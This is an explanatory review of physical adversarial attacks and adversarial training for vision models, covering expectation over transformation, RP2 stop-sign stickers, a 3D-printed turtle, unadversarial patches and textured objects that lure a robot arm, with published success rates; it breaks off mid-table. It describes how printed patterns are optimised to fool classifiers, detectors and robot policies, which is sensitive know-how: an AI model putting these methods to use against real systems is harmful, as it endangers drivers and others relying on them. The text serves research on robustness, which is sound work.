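# Adversarial training and fine-tuning against changes in camera viewpoint and scale: does robustness to simulated conditions carry over to real capture?

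## What changes between a simulated view and a photograph, and how transfer is measured

An image classifier takes an image and returns a label, such as "stop sign" or "turtle", from a fixed list. An object detector returns a box around each object it finds, with a label and a confidence score. Most current classifiers and detectors are neural networks. Developers train them by adjusting millions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs match the labels on a large collection of example images.

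Both kinds of model make more mistakes when the camera is at an odd angle, the object is far away or the light is bad. Photographing every object from every position would take far too long, so researchers usually simulate these conditions in software. They rotate, shrink, blur or darken existing images, or render new views from a three-dimensional model. Real capture means photographing or filming a physical object with a physical camera. A model trained on simulated conditions usually gets better at handling them, but measuring how much of that improvement carries over to real capture requires testing the model on real images.

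Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, define an adversarial example as an input that someone has modified very slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern placed on or near an object. It covers only a limited area but may have any colours, so the change need not be slight. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "physically realizable" for attacks that people can carry out on real objects, such as printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition. Designers of such patterns commonly optimise them for their average effect over randomly drawn simulated conditions, a method known as expectation over transformation (EOT).

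On the training side, the simplest use of simulated conditions is augmentation: developers add altered copies of images to the training data and draw the alterations at random. They can do so from the start, or by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further. Adversarial training replaces the random draw with a search for the alteration that currently hurts the model most. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one formula:

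$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, written as a list of pixel values, and $y$ is its correct label. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of these pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\delta$ is a change to the image, and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters.

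The inner maximum in the formula is the attack, which searches for the allowed change that produces the greatest loss while the model stays fixed. In practice, the developer repeatedly shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, moving the result back inside $S$ whenever it falls outside. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the average loss on these worst cases across the data. Mądry and colleagues defined $S$ to let every pixel change by up to a small fixed amount. Researchers who care about viewpoint can instead define $S$ as a range of camera positions, and a newly rendered view then replaces $x+\delta$.

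If the worst-case loss is very small, no change allowed by $S$ can make the model fail. This guarantee covers only changes in $S$, so it doesn't apply to a photograph of a sign with sun glare on it unless $S$ includes glare. Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images, a trade-off that NIST describes as inherent.

### Viewpoint and scale

A viewpoint is the camera's position and orientation relative to the object, described by six numbers. Three are translations (sideways, up or down, and nearer or farther), and three are rotations. Yaw turns the camera left or right, pitch tilts it up or down, and roll turns it around the line it points along. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026), a method for testing patches inside 3D reconstructions of real scenes, keeps the three rotations but gives the position in an equivalent form, as azimuth (the angle around the object), elevation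 and distance.

Rotating a camera in place is easier to simulate than moving it. Rotation reveals no hidden surfaces, so software can produce the new picture by warping the old one, as long as the object stays in the frame. When the camera moves, some surfaces come into view and others disappear. Warping still works for a flat object such as a road sign, because there is nothing behind its front face to reveal, but for a mug or a car the researcher needs a 3D model or a reconstruction from many photographs.

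Scale, the size of the object in the image, follows from the geometry of a pinhole camera:

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × object width ÷ distance

The focal length in pixels is the focal length of the lens divided by the width of one pixel on the sensor. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 0.75 m wide spans 1,000 × 0.75 ÷ 5 = 150 pixels at 5 m and 30 pixels at 25 m. A 0.10 m sticker on the sign shrinks from 20 pixels to 4 over the same distances. Turning the sign away from the camera multiplies its width in the image by roughly the cosine of the angle, so a 60-degree turn roughly halves it.

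| Distance | Sign, facing the camera | Sticker, facing the camera | Sign, turned 60° | Sticker, turned 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 150 px | 20 px | 75 px | 10 px |
| 25 m | 30 px | 4 px | 15 px | 2 px |

A square sticker that is 4 pixels wide in an image has only sixteen pixels, however detailed its design. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) explain that as a patch shrinks in the image, neighbouring colours mix and fine detail smooths out, which weakens the attack. Shrinking an image file has much the same effect as stepping back, and most models work on resized images. If the software halves the image's width and height before passing it to the model, every figure in the table halves too. Cropping also matters, partly because it affects the object sizes in the training images.

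### What the software usually leaves out

Software simulates geometry well, but much of the rest of a photograph comes from steps that a simulation may skip or only roughly imitate.

A simulation can leave out the colour errors that printing introduces. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, found significant colour errors even in good commercial 3D printing, and the errors varied from one print to the next. They dealt with this by adding random colour errors to the simulation, which is possible only once someone knows about the problem.

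*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) covers the three main camera settings. A higher ISO (the sensor's sensitivity) brightens the image and can add noise. A slower shutter lets in more light but blurs anything that moves. A wider aperture also lets in more light but keeps less of the scene in focus. Brightness is therefore tied to noise, blur and focus in a real camera, whereas a program that brightens a finished file changes only brightness. The original electrical signal also limits later editing. If a bright patch of sky has saturated the sensor, no edit can bring back the detail.

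Glare depends on the combination of material, lamp and angle, and a simulation that treats surfaces as matt produces none. Simulated backgrounds are also often simpler than real streets or kitchens. Athalye and colleagues, for example, rendered their objects against solid colours. Yuan and Zhang's method starts from real scenes, but they still list shadows, weather, motion blur, print artifacts and surface reflectance among the effects they did not model.

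The easiest way to test a patch is to paste it onto an image as a flat overlay, perhaps rotated or stretched a little. Yuan and Zhang point out that the overlay can still appear to face the camera in views where a real patch would be oblique, partly out of sight or too small to matter. This kind of error makes the attack look more effective than it is. Other omissions, such as sensor noise, can bias the result in either direction, because noise can spoil the fine pattern of a patch but also make the object itself harder to recognise. A simulation can therefore understate or overstate a model's robustness.

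Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can write down the true distribution of physical conditions. The designer therefore picks a substitute distribution and optimises over it, with no guarantee for conditions outside it.

### Three questions that people run together

One way to measure transfer is to test whether training on simulated conditions improves a model's accuracy on ordinary photographs, where no attacker is involved but the camera is in an awkward position.

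Testing whether training against simulated attacks helps a model resist physical ones requires a printed attack and two models, one with the training and one without. If only the defended model is tested on a printed patch and it does well, the training may not be the reason, because printing and photographing the patch may have made it ineffective.

One test of transfer is whether an attack optimised over simulated conditions also works physically. If it does, the model is vulnerable in real use. Attackers have an easier task than defenders, who must handle whatever inputs the model receives. For an attacker, a crude simulation can be good enough if its range is wide enough to include the real conditions, and only one of ten patterns needs to work.

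Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. If an adversarial patch still works when photographed, the simulated views were close enough to real ones for that patch, but training a classifier on the same views may not help it recognize chairs in ordinary photographs.

Researchers disagree about how far synthetic tests can be trusted as a guide to performance on ordinary photographs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions and found that robustness to software-made changes often carried over little or not at all to unmodified images from new sources. Training on larger and more varied data was the main thing that helped, though not in every case.

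Two later papers report more encouraging results for semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel. Both compare simulated corruptions with ACDC, a set of real images taken in bad weather and at night. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) reports correlations between the two of about 0.69 to 0.86, depending on the accuracy measure. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) also finds a very strong correlation for the average over all corruptions. Individually, simulated snow correlated well with the real images, but simulated fog and brightness correlated only weakly.

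These findings conflict less than they appear to. A generally better model tends to score higher on both tests, and that alone produces a correlation. Taori and colleagues tried to remove this effect, and the remaining correlation was small. A simulated test can therefore be a fair guide to which of two models is better without showing that training on the simulated changes would improve either model. Neither of the optimistic comparisons involves camera position.

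### Reading the scores

Accuracy is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly. Detectors can miss objects, invent them or put the box in the wrong place, so they are usually scored by average precision. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. Lowering the confidence required for a box to count usually raises recall and lowers precision, and average precision summarises precision over the whole range of recall. In AP50, a box is right if it has the right label and its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area that the two boxes cover together. This is fairly lenient, since a box of exactly the right size can sit a third of its width too far to one side and still pass.

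Attack success rate is the share of test images on which an attack makes the model fail. "Fail" can mean giving any wrong answer or giving the specific wrong answer the attacker wanted, which is harder to achieve. The measurement also depends on which images are counted. Kurakin and colleagues count only images that the model gets right when clean and wrong when attacked digitally, and report the "destruction rate", the share of these that the model gets right again after someone prints and photographs the attacked versions.

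Measuring how well training on simulated conditions transfers requires both the model's accuracy gain on simulated views and its gain on photographs. Suppose fine-tuning raises a hypothetical classifier's accuracy from 60% to 85% on rendered views and from 70% to 75% on photographs. The simulated gain is 25 points and the real gain is 5, so a fifth of the gain has carried over. The real gain alone doesn't show this, because 5 points would be full transfer if the simulated gain had also been 5. Both gains must come from the same model before and after the same training, or differences between models could affect the comparison. The starting accuracy also matters. A model that already classifies 97% of the photographs correctly can gain only 3 more points, and accuracy is often that high because the photographs show objects from the usual front view.

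Taori and colleagues give an example of how a single score can mislead. One model falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the new one, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores higher on the new test, but it loses 14 points, while the first loses 5. Their "effective robustness" is a model's accuracy on the new test minus the accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard accuracy would reach. Their "relative robustness" is the change in accuracy on the new test that the special training produces. One can be positive while the other is negative. On a set of video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, so they were more accurate than their standard accuracy would predict. But for one common type of network, relative robustness averaged minus 8.5 points, so these models were less accurate than the ones they came from.

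Attack results need a different correction, because models also fail when there is no attack. In one set of randomly chosen images, Kurakin and colleagues found that printing and photographing clean pictures, indoors and nearly straight on, lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 79.8%. Their destruction rate does not correct for this, so an error caused by the photograph alone still counts as a success for the attack. Yuan and Zhang instead use "attack gain", the failure rate with the patch minus the failure rate without it under the same conditions. If a detector misses a sign in 70% of distant views with a patch and in 40% without one, the attack gain is 30 percentage points.

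An unmarked object is the obvious control, and Athalye and colleagues photographed unaltered 3D prints, which the classifier labelled correctly every time. With a patch it is worth going further, since any rectangle stuck on a person covers part of the person. Bagley and colleagues therefore tested random noise too. In their digital test, noise alone lowered a detector's average precision from 100 to about 92, and an optimised patch from earlier work lowered it to about 25. So about 8 of those 75 lost points would have gone with any busy rectangle. (The 100 is there by construction, as the detector's own output on clean images served as the correct answer.)

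The control matters even more when distance varies. In 540 frames shot on a phone, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that a detector's average precision against a printed patch rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew from 0 to 9 m, so the patch became less effective. But Bagley and colleagues, filming life-sized cardboard figures from 2 to 9 m, found that the figures generally became harder to detect with distance even without an attack. If the same happened in the phone footage, the 25-point rise understates how much of its effect the patch lost.

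Evidence that a defence works also depends on the attack used to test it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, by an attacker who knows how it works and is limited only by the agreed threat model. Reusing patches made for an undefended model is a much weaker test. Even a defence tested with attacks meant to be adaptive may still fail. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around thirteen published defences whose inventors had attempted adaptive tests of their own. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own. A physical test therefore requires optimising, printing and photographing a new pattern for every defended model.

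## A printed page and a 3D-printed turtle: patterns optimised over simulated views

### Photographed from the front

The simplest way to test whether an attacked image still works when photographed is to print it and take a picture. Kurakin and colleagues did this with Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. They altered the images in three ways, never changing any colour value by more than a limit ε on a scale from 0 to 255. Their "fast" method takes a single step, moving every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The "basic iterative" method takes many small steps, and the "least-likely class" method takes small steps towards the label that the classifier considers least probable for that image. At ε = 16, the largest limit in the printed tests, people notice slight noise at most.

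The researchers printed clean and attacked images on an office printer, with a QR code in each corner of the sheet, and photographed the sheets with a handheld phone. Software then located the codes, warped each photograph to move them to preset positions, and cropped out each image as a square of its original size. The researchers did not carefully control the angle or distance, but they pointed the phone roughly straight at the page, and the warping corrected most of the remaining tilt. The experiment therefore tested the effects of printing, lighting and the camera, but hardly tested changes in viewpoint.

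Each condition had 102 randomly chosen images, so one image accounts for about one percentage point. The table gives the attack gain at ε = 16, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Attack | Gain on image files | Gain on photographs | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 49.0 points | 43.4 points | 89% |
| Basic iterative | 53.0 points | 23.9 points | 45% |
| Least-likely class | 78.4 points | 11.1 points | 14% |

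The attack that was strongest on the image files was the weakest after printing and photographing. The destruction rates, which track individual images, put the attacks in the same order: 12.5% for the fast method, 40.4% for the basic iterative one and 72.2% for least-likely class. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods find subtler changes, which depend on exact combinations of pixel values that printing and photographing disrupt. When the images were limited to those on which the attack had fooled the classifier with high confidence, the destruction rate for least-likely class rose to 87.5%, so a confident error on the file was no sign that the attack would survive.

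They also made simple changes in software to 1,000 images. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative attacks and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80–90% of the iterative attacks. Blur and noise therefore probably caused more of the failures on printed pages than the brightness of the room did.

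### Why the effect fades when the camera moves

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers, and these attacks choose a separate change for each cell. If the camera rolls by 15 degrees or moves back, every part of the picture lands in different cells, and each new cell blends several old ones. A change that raised the loss in its old position may not affect the loss in its new one, or may lower it.

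Xiang, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Adversarial Attacks Using an Affine-Invariant Gradient Estimator*, measured this fading in software. An ordinary iterative attack succeeded on 100% of upright images, on 73–75% after a rotation of 15 degrees and on 57–60% after 30 degrees. When they also shifted the images by 20 pixels and halved their size, success fell to 38.7%. These rates count only images that the classifier labelled correctly under the same conditions without an attack.

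Expectation over transformation, the method that Athalye and colleagues introduced, deals with this by putting the movement into the optimisation. The designer looks for the altered image $x'$ that makes the following expression as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_{\text{target}}\mid t(x'))\big]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),\,t(x))\big]$$

$T$ is the distribution of simulated conditions, and $t$ is one random draw from it, such as "rotate by 12 degrees and darken slightly". $P$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the attacker's chosen label, $y_{\text{target}}$, after $t$ is applied. The second term penalises visible changes. In it, $d$ measures how different the attacker's image $x'$ and the original look under the same condition, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Because nobody can compute the average over every possible condition,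 the program draws a fresh batch of conditions at each step, works out which small change to $x'$ would help most across the batch, and makes that change.

The pattern that works best for one view can do worse than another pattern on average across several views. In the made-up example below, three views are equally likely, and the figures are the probabilities the classifier gives to the attacker's label.

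| Pattern | Front | From the left | From the right | Mean probability | Mean logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.38 | −1.77 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.43 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.66 | −1.54 |

An attack optimised for the front view alone would select A over B, although A is nearly useless from the sides. Pattern C has a slightly higher mean probability than B, but the formula averages logarithms, and the logarithm of a probability near zero is a large negative number, so the view in which C fails greatly lowers its score. If the attacker's label wins whenever its probability is above one half, B fools the classifier in all three views, C in two and A in one. A pattern can still have a good average despite a weak view, especially if it does well in nearly all of several hundred conditions.

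### From renderings to photographs

For a solid object, $x$ is the texture, meaning the colours wrapped around the shape, and $t$ renders the object in a random pose. With the pose and lighting fixed, each pixel of the rendering is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the program can easily trace how a change in the texture alters the picture. Athalye and colleagues drew their conditions evenly from these ranges:

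| Condition | Flat images, in software | Solid objects, for printing |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | up to 22.5° either way, within the image | any, in three dimensions |
| Size or distance | 0.9 to 1.4 times the original size | camera 2.5 to 3.0 units away |
| Brightness | shift of up to 5% of the full range | shift of up to 15%, and scaling by 0.5 to 2 |
| Colour error in each channel | none | shift of up to 15%, and scaling by 0.7 to 1.3 |
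| Random noise | standard deviation up to 10% of the full range | the same |

The rotations cover every side of the object, but the distances are nearly constant. By the pinhole formula, varying the distance from 2.5 to 3.0 changes the object's size in the image by a factor of only 1.2, so the results for solid objects concern viewpoint far more than scale. Athalye and colleagues did not test which of the ranges mattered most.

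In software, they made 1,000 flat images with random target labels and tested each under 1,000 random conditions. The classifier gave the attacker's label 96.4% of the time. For solid objects, they used ten 3D models with 20 target labels each and rendered each of the 200 textures in 100 random poses. The classifier gave the attacker's label in 83.4% of these renderings on average, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points because some textures did much worse. It recognised the unaltered models in only 68.8% of random poses, so these poses are hard even without an attack.

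They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball in colour, with patterns meant to make a classifier label the turtle a rifle and the baseball an espresso. They took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it and moving it up and down.

| Printed object | Attacker's label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier never mislabelled the unaltered prints, so if any error counts, the attack gain was 98 points for the turtle and 90 for the baseball. Many of the wrong labels other than the target were close to it. The classifier often labelled the turtle as a revolver or a holster, and the baseball as coffee or a bakery.

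The gap between the simulated 83.4% and the 82% and 59% measured in photographs is not a measure of the loss in transfer, because the simulated figure is an average over 200 textures that the researchers optimised without lighting changes, noise or colour errors. They give no simulated rate for the two textures they printed. The photographer also chose the viewpoints by hand. The photographs do show that an object can fool a classifier from nearly every side, which many researchers had doubted after seeing ordinary attacks fail. Robustness to a wider range of conditions generally requires a more visible change to the object.

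Xiang and colleagues worked with many more prints, though only flat ones. Instead of sampling repeatedly as EOT does, their method calculates the most damaging change for the untransformed image and then blurs that change, which approximates averaging over small shifts. It blurs the change again in polar coordinates (distance and angle from the centre) to account for rotations and small changes of size, since a rotation is a shift in angle and a small change of size is roughly a shift in distance. The method took 566 seconds for 1,000 images, compared with 56,580 for their version of EOT.

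In software they tested rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and sizes from 0.5 to 1.5. They used narrower ranges for the physical test because physical conditions such as lighting already lower the classifier's accuracy considerably. They printed all 1,000 attacked images and rephotographed them at rotations of up to 15 degrees and sizes down to 0.8 of full size. The rotation is within the plane of the image, so none of the settings involves an oblique view. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on the photographs, and lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

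| How the attack was optimised | 0°, full size | 5°, 0.9 size | 15°, 0.8 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOT | 24.3% | 21.6% | 18.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 11.8% | 12.7% | 15.3% |
| The same, plus shifts | 10.7% | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| The same, plus shifts, rotation and size | 10.5% | 5.5% | 5.6% |

The table gives no figure for clean prints, so readers can't calculate an attack gain from it or compare it directly with the success rates in software. They can still compare its rows with each other. With the camera straight on, the full method was barely better than random resizing and padding (10.5% against 11.8%). At 15 degrees the gap was nearly ten points, so allowing for movement helped most when the camera had moved. Most of that improvement came from the shifts alone, and rotation and size added only two points. Some of the benefit may have little to do with viewpoint, because blurring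 makes a pattern smoother, and a smoother pattern should also work better in a slightly blurred photograph.

EOT's poor results are harder to reconcile with its success with the turtle. This version of EOT was already weaker in software, where its success rate stayed at about 82% at every rotation tested, while the best rival's ranged from 95% to nearly 100%. Xiang and colleagues ran it for only 50 steps with 50 samples, and a longer run might have done better.

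### Patterns that help recognition

Reversing this optimisation can make objects easier to recognise. In *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) designed patches for people who control the objects as well as the camera, such as the operator of a drone and its landing pad. They pasted each patch onto ImageNet photographs of its category at random positions, sizes and rotations, and adjusted it to lower the classifier's loss. On images with simulated noise, blur, fog and similar damage, a patch 5% the size of the image raised accuracy by an average of 31.7 points.

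For the physical test they printed patches on an inkjet printer and taped them to the tops of two toys and two household objects. They chose 18 camera positions and took one photograph with the patch and one without it at each. That makes 144 photographs in all, and every published percentage is a count out of 18:

| Object | Correct without the patch | Correct with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Toy racing car | 4 of 18 (22%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |
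| Eggnog container | 4 of 18 (22%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Coffee pot | 7 of 18 (39%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Toy warplane | 12 of 18 (67%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |

(A caption in the paper puts the car without its patch at 27%, but no count out of 18 rounds to 27%, so the 22% in the results table is more likely to be right.)

The car's gain of 11 photographs is too large to be chance. The warplane's gain of 16 points comes from only three photographs and could be chance. If the patch had no effect and three results happened to change, all three would change in the same direction a quarter of the time. Over all four objects, correct answers rose from 27 to 48 out of 72, or by 29 points. That is close to the 31.7 points in simulation, but the match may be a coincidence because the objects and conditions were so different.

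Salman and colleagues did not specifically account for printing or room lighting when they designed the patches, but the patches still worked when printed and used under room lighting. However, their physical test had no control with a different sticker, or with the "racer" patch on something other than a car, so the classifier may have been recognising the patch more than the toy underneath. That might not matter to a factory marking its own parts, but it makes these results weak evidence of better recognition of the car itself from odd angles.

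### The same objects in simulation and in front of a robot

*Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports both simulated and real rates for the same object, whereas the turtle and the toy car have no matching simulated rate. The target was a robot policy, a neural network that turns images from a camera on the robot's wrist into arm movements. The camera moves throughout the task, so a pattern has to keep working as the viewing angle and distance change.

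They optimised the textures of solid objects with EOT, drawing the views from the robot's own simulated movements. They started with distant views, where only coarse shapes are visible, and gradually moved to close ones, where fine detail matters. They also compared a solid object with a flat patch in simulation. When the camera was within 10 degrees of head-on, the patch lured the robot in 73% of runs and the solid object in 78%. At 70 to 90 degrees, the rates fell to 10.6% and 34.2%. Both lost most of their effect at steep angles, but the patch lost more because its visible area shrinks so much.

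In the real trials, a Fetch robot with a wrist camera had to reach a soup can in setting A and a cube-shaped object in setting B. Lee and colleagues ran 30 trials for each combination of setting and adversarial object.

| Setting and adversarial object | Lured to the object, simulated | Lured, real | Missed its target, simulated | Missed, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cube | 71.6% | 60.0% | 80.6% | 73.3% |
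| A, cylinder | 76.2% | 73.3% | 84.6% | 76.7% |
| B, cube | 72.8% | 50.0% | 83.0% | 60.0% |
| B, cylinder | 75.4% | 53.3% | 85.4% | 63.3% |

Averaged over the four rows, the lure worked in 74% of simulated runs and 59% of real ones (71 of 120), so about four fifths of the effect carried over to the real robot. A similar share carried over for missed targets, but that measure is less reliable. The simulated runs began only from positions in which the policy could succeed without an attack, and there is no matching count of how often the real robot missed with a harmless object on the table, so some of its misses may have been unrelated to the attack. The lure measure is less affected by this problem because a run counted as lured when the gripper came within 10 cm of one particular wrong object, which is less likely to happen when the robot fails without an attack.

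The loss also differed between settings. The cylinder lost 3 points as a lure in setting A, while both objects lost more than 20 in setting B. Each trial accounts for 3.3 points, so the individual rows are imprecise, but the difference between settings appears for both shapes.

Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to lighting, shadows and printing quality, even though they had varied the lighting during the optimisation. They did not separate these causes, so the printer's contribution is unknown, but their additional lighting trials suggest that changing light matters. In setting A, the lure worked in 50–57% of trials under steady dim or bright light, and in 37% when a monitor cast changing light over the scene.

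In this literature, results labelled "physical" can come from a simulator. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for patches optimised on footage of real robots but tested in simulation. Its one test on a real robot covered three tasks, repeated three times each. The robot failed every time, but the test was too small to compare with the simulated rates.

Patterns seem to survive real capture when they don't depend on exact pixel values, either because a crude method made them coarse or because their designer averaged over many views. But in all these experiments, the researchers fitted a pattern to a model whose parameters stayed fixed, so the photographs provide no evidence about training a model on simulated views.

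## Stickers on road signs: photographs, a moving car and production vehicles

### The dispute of 2017

As a car approaches a stop sign, the sign grows from a few pixels to a large part of the camera's image, and the viewing angle changes. A printed pattern has to keep working throughout the approach, whereas the 3D-printed turtle only had to work at a nearly constant distance. In 2017, two groups of researchers disagreed about whether any pattern could do this.

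Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, concluded that the adversarial patterns of the time were not a practical threat to object detectors. They attacked YOLO, a detector that processes the whole image in a single pass. They made three attacked versions of each of 100 photographs of stop signs, using the fast and iterative methods that Kurakin and colleagues had tested on printed pages, and L-BFGS, an older method that looks for the smallest change that works. They optimised each pattern for one image, without simulating changes in distance or angle. They then printed the cropped signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The prints were much smaller than road signs, so these distances correspond to viewing a full-size sign from several metres away.

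The table gives the share of photographs in which YOLO found the stop sign.

| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65% | 28% |
| Fast attack | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative attack | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS attack | 34% | 33% |

The iterative attack's gain fell from 36 points at 0.5 m to 1 point at 1.5 m. Lu and colleagues concluded that distance corrupts the pattern. That may well be true, but these figures are weak evidence for it because YOLO already missed 72% of the clean signs at 1.5 m, which left few detected signs for an attack to hide.

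A smaller test in the same paper had the opposite result. The researchers printed 30 signs with patterns optimised against a separate sign classifier, and again scored the photographs with YOLO. The fast pattern lowered the detection rate from 67% to 47% at 0.5 m and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 m, so it worked at least as well from farther away. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the patterns being coarser, so a camera can still pick them up at a distance.

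For the road test, they attached poster-sized prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen, recording two frames per second. YOLO labelled an attacked sign as a sports ball in two frames of one approach, but otherwise treated the attacked and clean prints much alike. They argued that a car could take a majority vote over many frames, so a pattern that works from only one distance would do little harm. They published no count of frames and acknowledged that their attack on the detector was relatively weak. It pushed all of YOLO's outputs towards zero, including box coordinates, when only the confidence in "stop sign" mattered.

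Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, built the changes of distance and angle into the optimisation. Their method, RP2, looks for the pattern $\delta$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\lambda\,\lVert M_x\cdot\delta\rVert_p \;+\; \mathrm{NPS} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\, J\big(f_\theta(x_i+T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)$$

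$M_x$ is a mask, with ones where stickers may go and zeros elsewhere. The first term measures the size of the change inside the mask, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that the printer cannot reproduce. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies the distances to all the printable colours, so an exact match contributes zero.

The last term is the attack. $X^V$ is a collection of images of the sign under different conditions, and $x_i$ is one of them. $T_i$ turns and resizes the pattern to fit the sign in that image, $f_\theta$ is the classifier, and the loss $J$ is small when the classifier's output matches the attacker's label $y^*$. This resembles expectation over transformation, except that $X^V$ includes real photographs taken from various distances and angles and in different light. Eykholt and colleagues also added synthetic crops, brightness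 changes and spatial changes. They expected purely synthetic changes to miss some physical effects, but they did not test a pattern optimised on synthetic changes alone, so we cannot tell from their results how much the photographs helped.

They first photographed each sign from 15 fixed positions between 5 and 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 m). These positions covered distance better than angle, because the camera stood at 45 or 60 degrees only at 5 feet and always faced the sign beyond 20 feet. They then mounted a phone on a car, started recording about 250 feet away, drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph and used every tenth frame. They counted an attack as successful only when the classifier gave the attacker's label to the attacked sign and the correct label to the clean sign under the same conditions.

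One target classifier, LISA-CNN, was trained on 17 kinds of US road sign and had 91% accuracy on its test set. The other, GTSRB-CNN, was trained on German road signs, with the German stop signs replaced by US ones, and had 95.7% accuracy.

| Pattern | Classifier | Fixed positions | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering a stop sign | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Black and white stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
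| Black and white stickers on a stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |
| Graffiti-like stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | 10 of 15 | not tested |
| Poster with a faded arrow, right-turn sign | LISA-CNN | 11 of 15 | not tested |

Distance affected the patterns in different ways. The graffiti stickers failed only within 10 feet and worked from all seven positions farther back. In another test, a sticker meant to make a classifier label a coffee mug as a cash machine worked from 10 of 14 positions, and all four failures were at 24 inches or more.

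Eykholt and colleagues cropped every sign out of its photograph by hand before passing it to the classifier. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) made this their main objection to an earlier version of the work. When a close crop is resized to 32 by 32 pixels, a distant sign fills the same grid as a near one and differs mainly in having less detail. Stretching the crop to a standard shape also removes much of the effect of an oblique view. A detector has to find the sign first, and its boxes are often slightly off, so the pattern appears in a different place within the box each time.

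Lu and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then labels them, on the other group's images and videos. Both detectors found the attacked signs about as well as real ones. The paper shows this with example frames and videos but gives no detection rates. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet produced a physical pattern that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

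The objection to close cropping was partly right. When Eykholt and colleagues replaced their hand-made crops with looser, partly random ones, the share of images that got the attacker's label fell from 100% to 70% for LISA-CNN and from 80% to 60% for GTSRB-CNN. But LISA-CNN still mislabelled 90% of the images, and GTSRB-CNN mislabelled all of them. The two groups' results are compatible because Eykholt and colleagues tested classifiers with a pattern designed to change a label, while the other group tested detectors.

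Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, then redesigned the attack for YOLO v2. This detector divides an image into a 19 by 19 grid and predicts five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 boxes, and it detects a stop sign if any one of them is confident enough. The new loss was therefore the highest stop-sign probability in any box, so each optimisation step targeted the box that was then most confident. The researchers also found the earlier range of conditions too narrow for a detector, so they added synthetic changes of size, position and perspective. They filmed the results from up to 30 feet (9 m) away and counted the frames in which the detector missed the sign.

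| Pattern and detector | Missed indoors | Missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Stickers, YOLO v2 | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Poster, Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% |

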